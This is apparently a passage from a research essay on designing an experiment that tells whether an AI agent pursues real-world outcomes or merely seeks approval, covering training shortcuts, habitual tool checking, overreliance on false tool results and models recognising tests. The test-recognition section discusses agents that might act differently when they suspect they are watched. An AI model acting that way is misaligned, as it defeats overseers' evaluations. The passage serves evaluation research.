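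If an agent puts little effort into the effect questions, the subtask score could understate its ability and so make it look more goal-directed than it is. Everitt and colleagues also caution that a count of measurements can't distinguish persistence from habit, because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action.

### Training on similar puzzles

The normal office tests whether a model has learned only to distrust the obvious command, which could happen if it practised on tasks with swapped labels. Such a model would pass in the swapped office but run the wrong command in the normal one. Models made a similar mistake when they kept recommending the demanding option after researchers removed a hidden constraint.

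A subtler shortcut is to switch to the other command whenever the log contradicts the label. Adding a third command, such as `print`, would expose this shortcut, just as a third tool would in the game of locked chests.

The design cannot rule out that training taught the model a general method, such as reading the log, estimating each command's effect and choosing the best one for the goal. But if the model uses this method on new commands, under both goals, its choices depend on their consequences, which is what a world-directed target means. How it learned the method is a separate question. To test whether training produced the ability, the experimenter has to control the training data, as the designers of that game did.

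### A learned habit of checking

An agent may also have learned to look things up before acting, because careful people do so in its training data. Suppose the office has a command called `inspect`, which shows the current wiring. An agent that runs it before choosing could be following a routine, so running it doesn't by itself show that the agent cares about the outcome.

The experimenter can vary whether inspection is useful. If an agent treats the normal and swapped rules as equally likely, either command gives it a 50% chance of meeting the goal. Inspecting the wiring first would raise this to 80%, a gain of 30 percentage points. When the prompt already states the rules, inspecting adds nothing. Okcu and colleagues similarly calculate how much an agent in their grid world could expect to gain from knowing the current state before it moves. A state pursuer should inspect much more often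 when the result could change its choice, especially if each inspection carries a small penalty. An agent with a fixed habit should inspect equally often in both cases.

An agent in the office could inspect the wiring, fail to use what it found, and still run `send`. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found a similar problem when it gave 14 models tools that returned plausible but false results. On average, the models adopted more than a third of the false results from each tool, and 68.0% of those from web search. They often made additional tool calls, and in their reasoning they sometimes questioned a result or even stated the correct answer.

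These variations can expose a rigid habit, but not one that responds to the value of information. The models were less likely to adopt false results when prompted to verify them, so checking can also depend on how a request is worded. The experimenter should keep instructions about checking the same in all conditions.

### Recognising the test

An office where `archive` delivers files may look artificial to a model, and models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models distinguished transcripts of tests from those of ordinary use with AUROC scores of 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. The models were asked to make this distinction, so the study does not show whether they would recognise a test unprompted or change their behaviour.

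If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the activations of all six models they studied, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts showed no sign that it recognised the test. Whether recognition affects behaviour is less clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently.

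Test recognition most weakens the comparison between the approval seeker and the state pursuer. An approval seeker that suspects a test may assume that someone will inspect the record regardless of the prompt. It would then choose the effective command in unchecked runs too, making it indistinguishable from a state pursuer.

The experimenter could give the swap an ordinary cause, such as a faulty software update, and ask the model in separate sessions how much each version resembles a test. If it makes the same choices in versions it rates very differently, recognition of a test is a less likely explanation. This wouldn't rule that explanation out, because even the least suspicious version might still look like a test. Running the experiment in a real office would be more convincing, but deliberately misrouting a company's contracts would cause harm.

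### A target that lasts only as long as the prompt

A final objection is that the agent may try to deliver the contract only because the prompt tells it to. Without the ticket, its choices might have nothing to do with delivery. Everitt and colleagues' method has the same limitation.

The experiment does not rule out this possibility, and the non-delivery tickets require the agent's target to change with the prompt. A state pursuer in this experiment has a world-directed target for the duration of a ticket, which is enough to meet the definition of a target.

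To test whether the agent has a target that persists without a stated goal, the experimenter could remove the goal from the ticket and ask the agent only to run one command on the file. If the agent still tends to choose whichever command delivers the contract, in both offices and under various command names, the tendency probably comes from training. If its choices no longer depend on what the commands do, the target depended on the ticket. The experimenter would also have to try prompts that imply no purpose, because a file in an outbox suggests that someone wants to send it.
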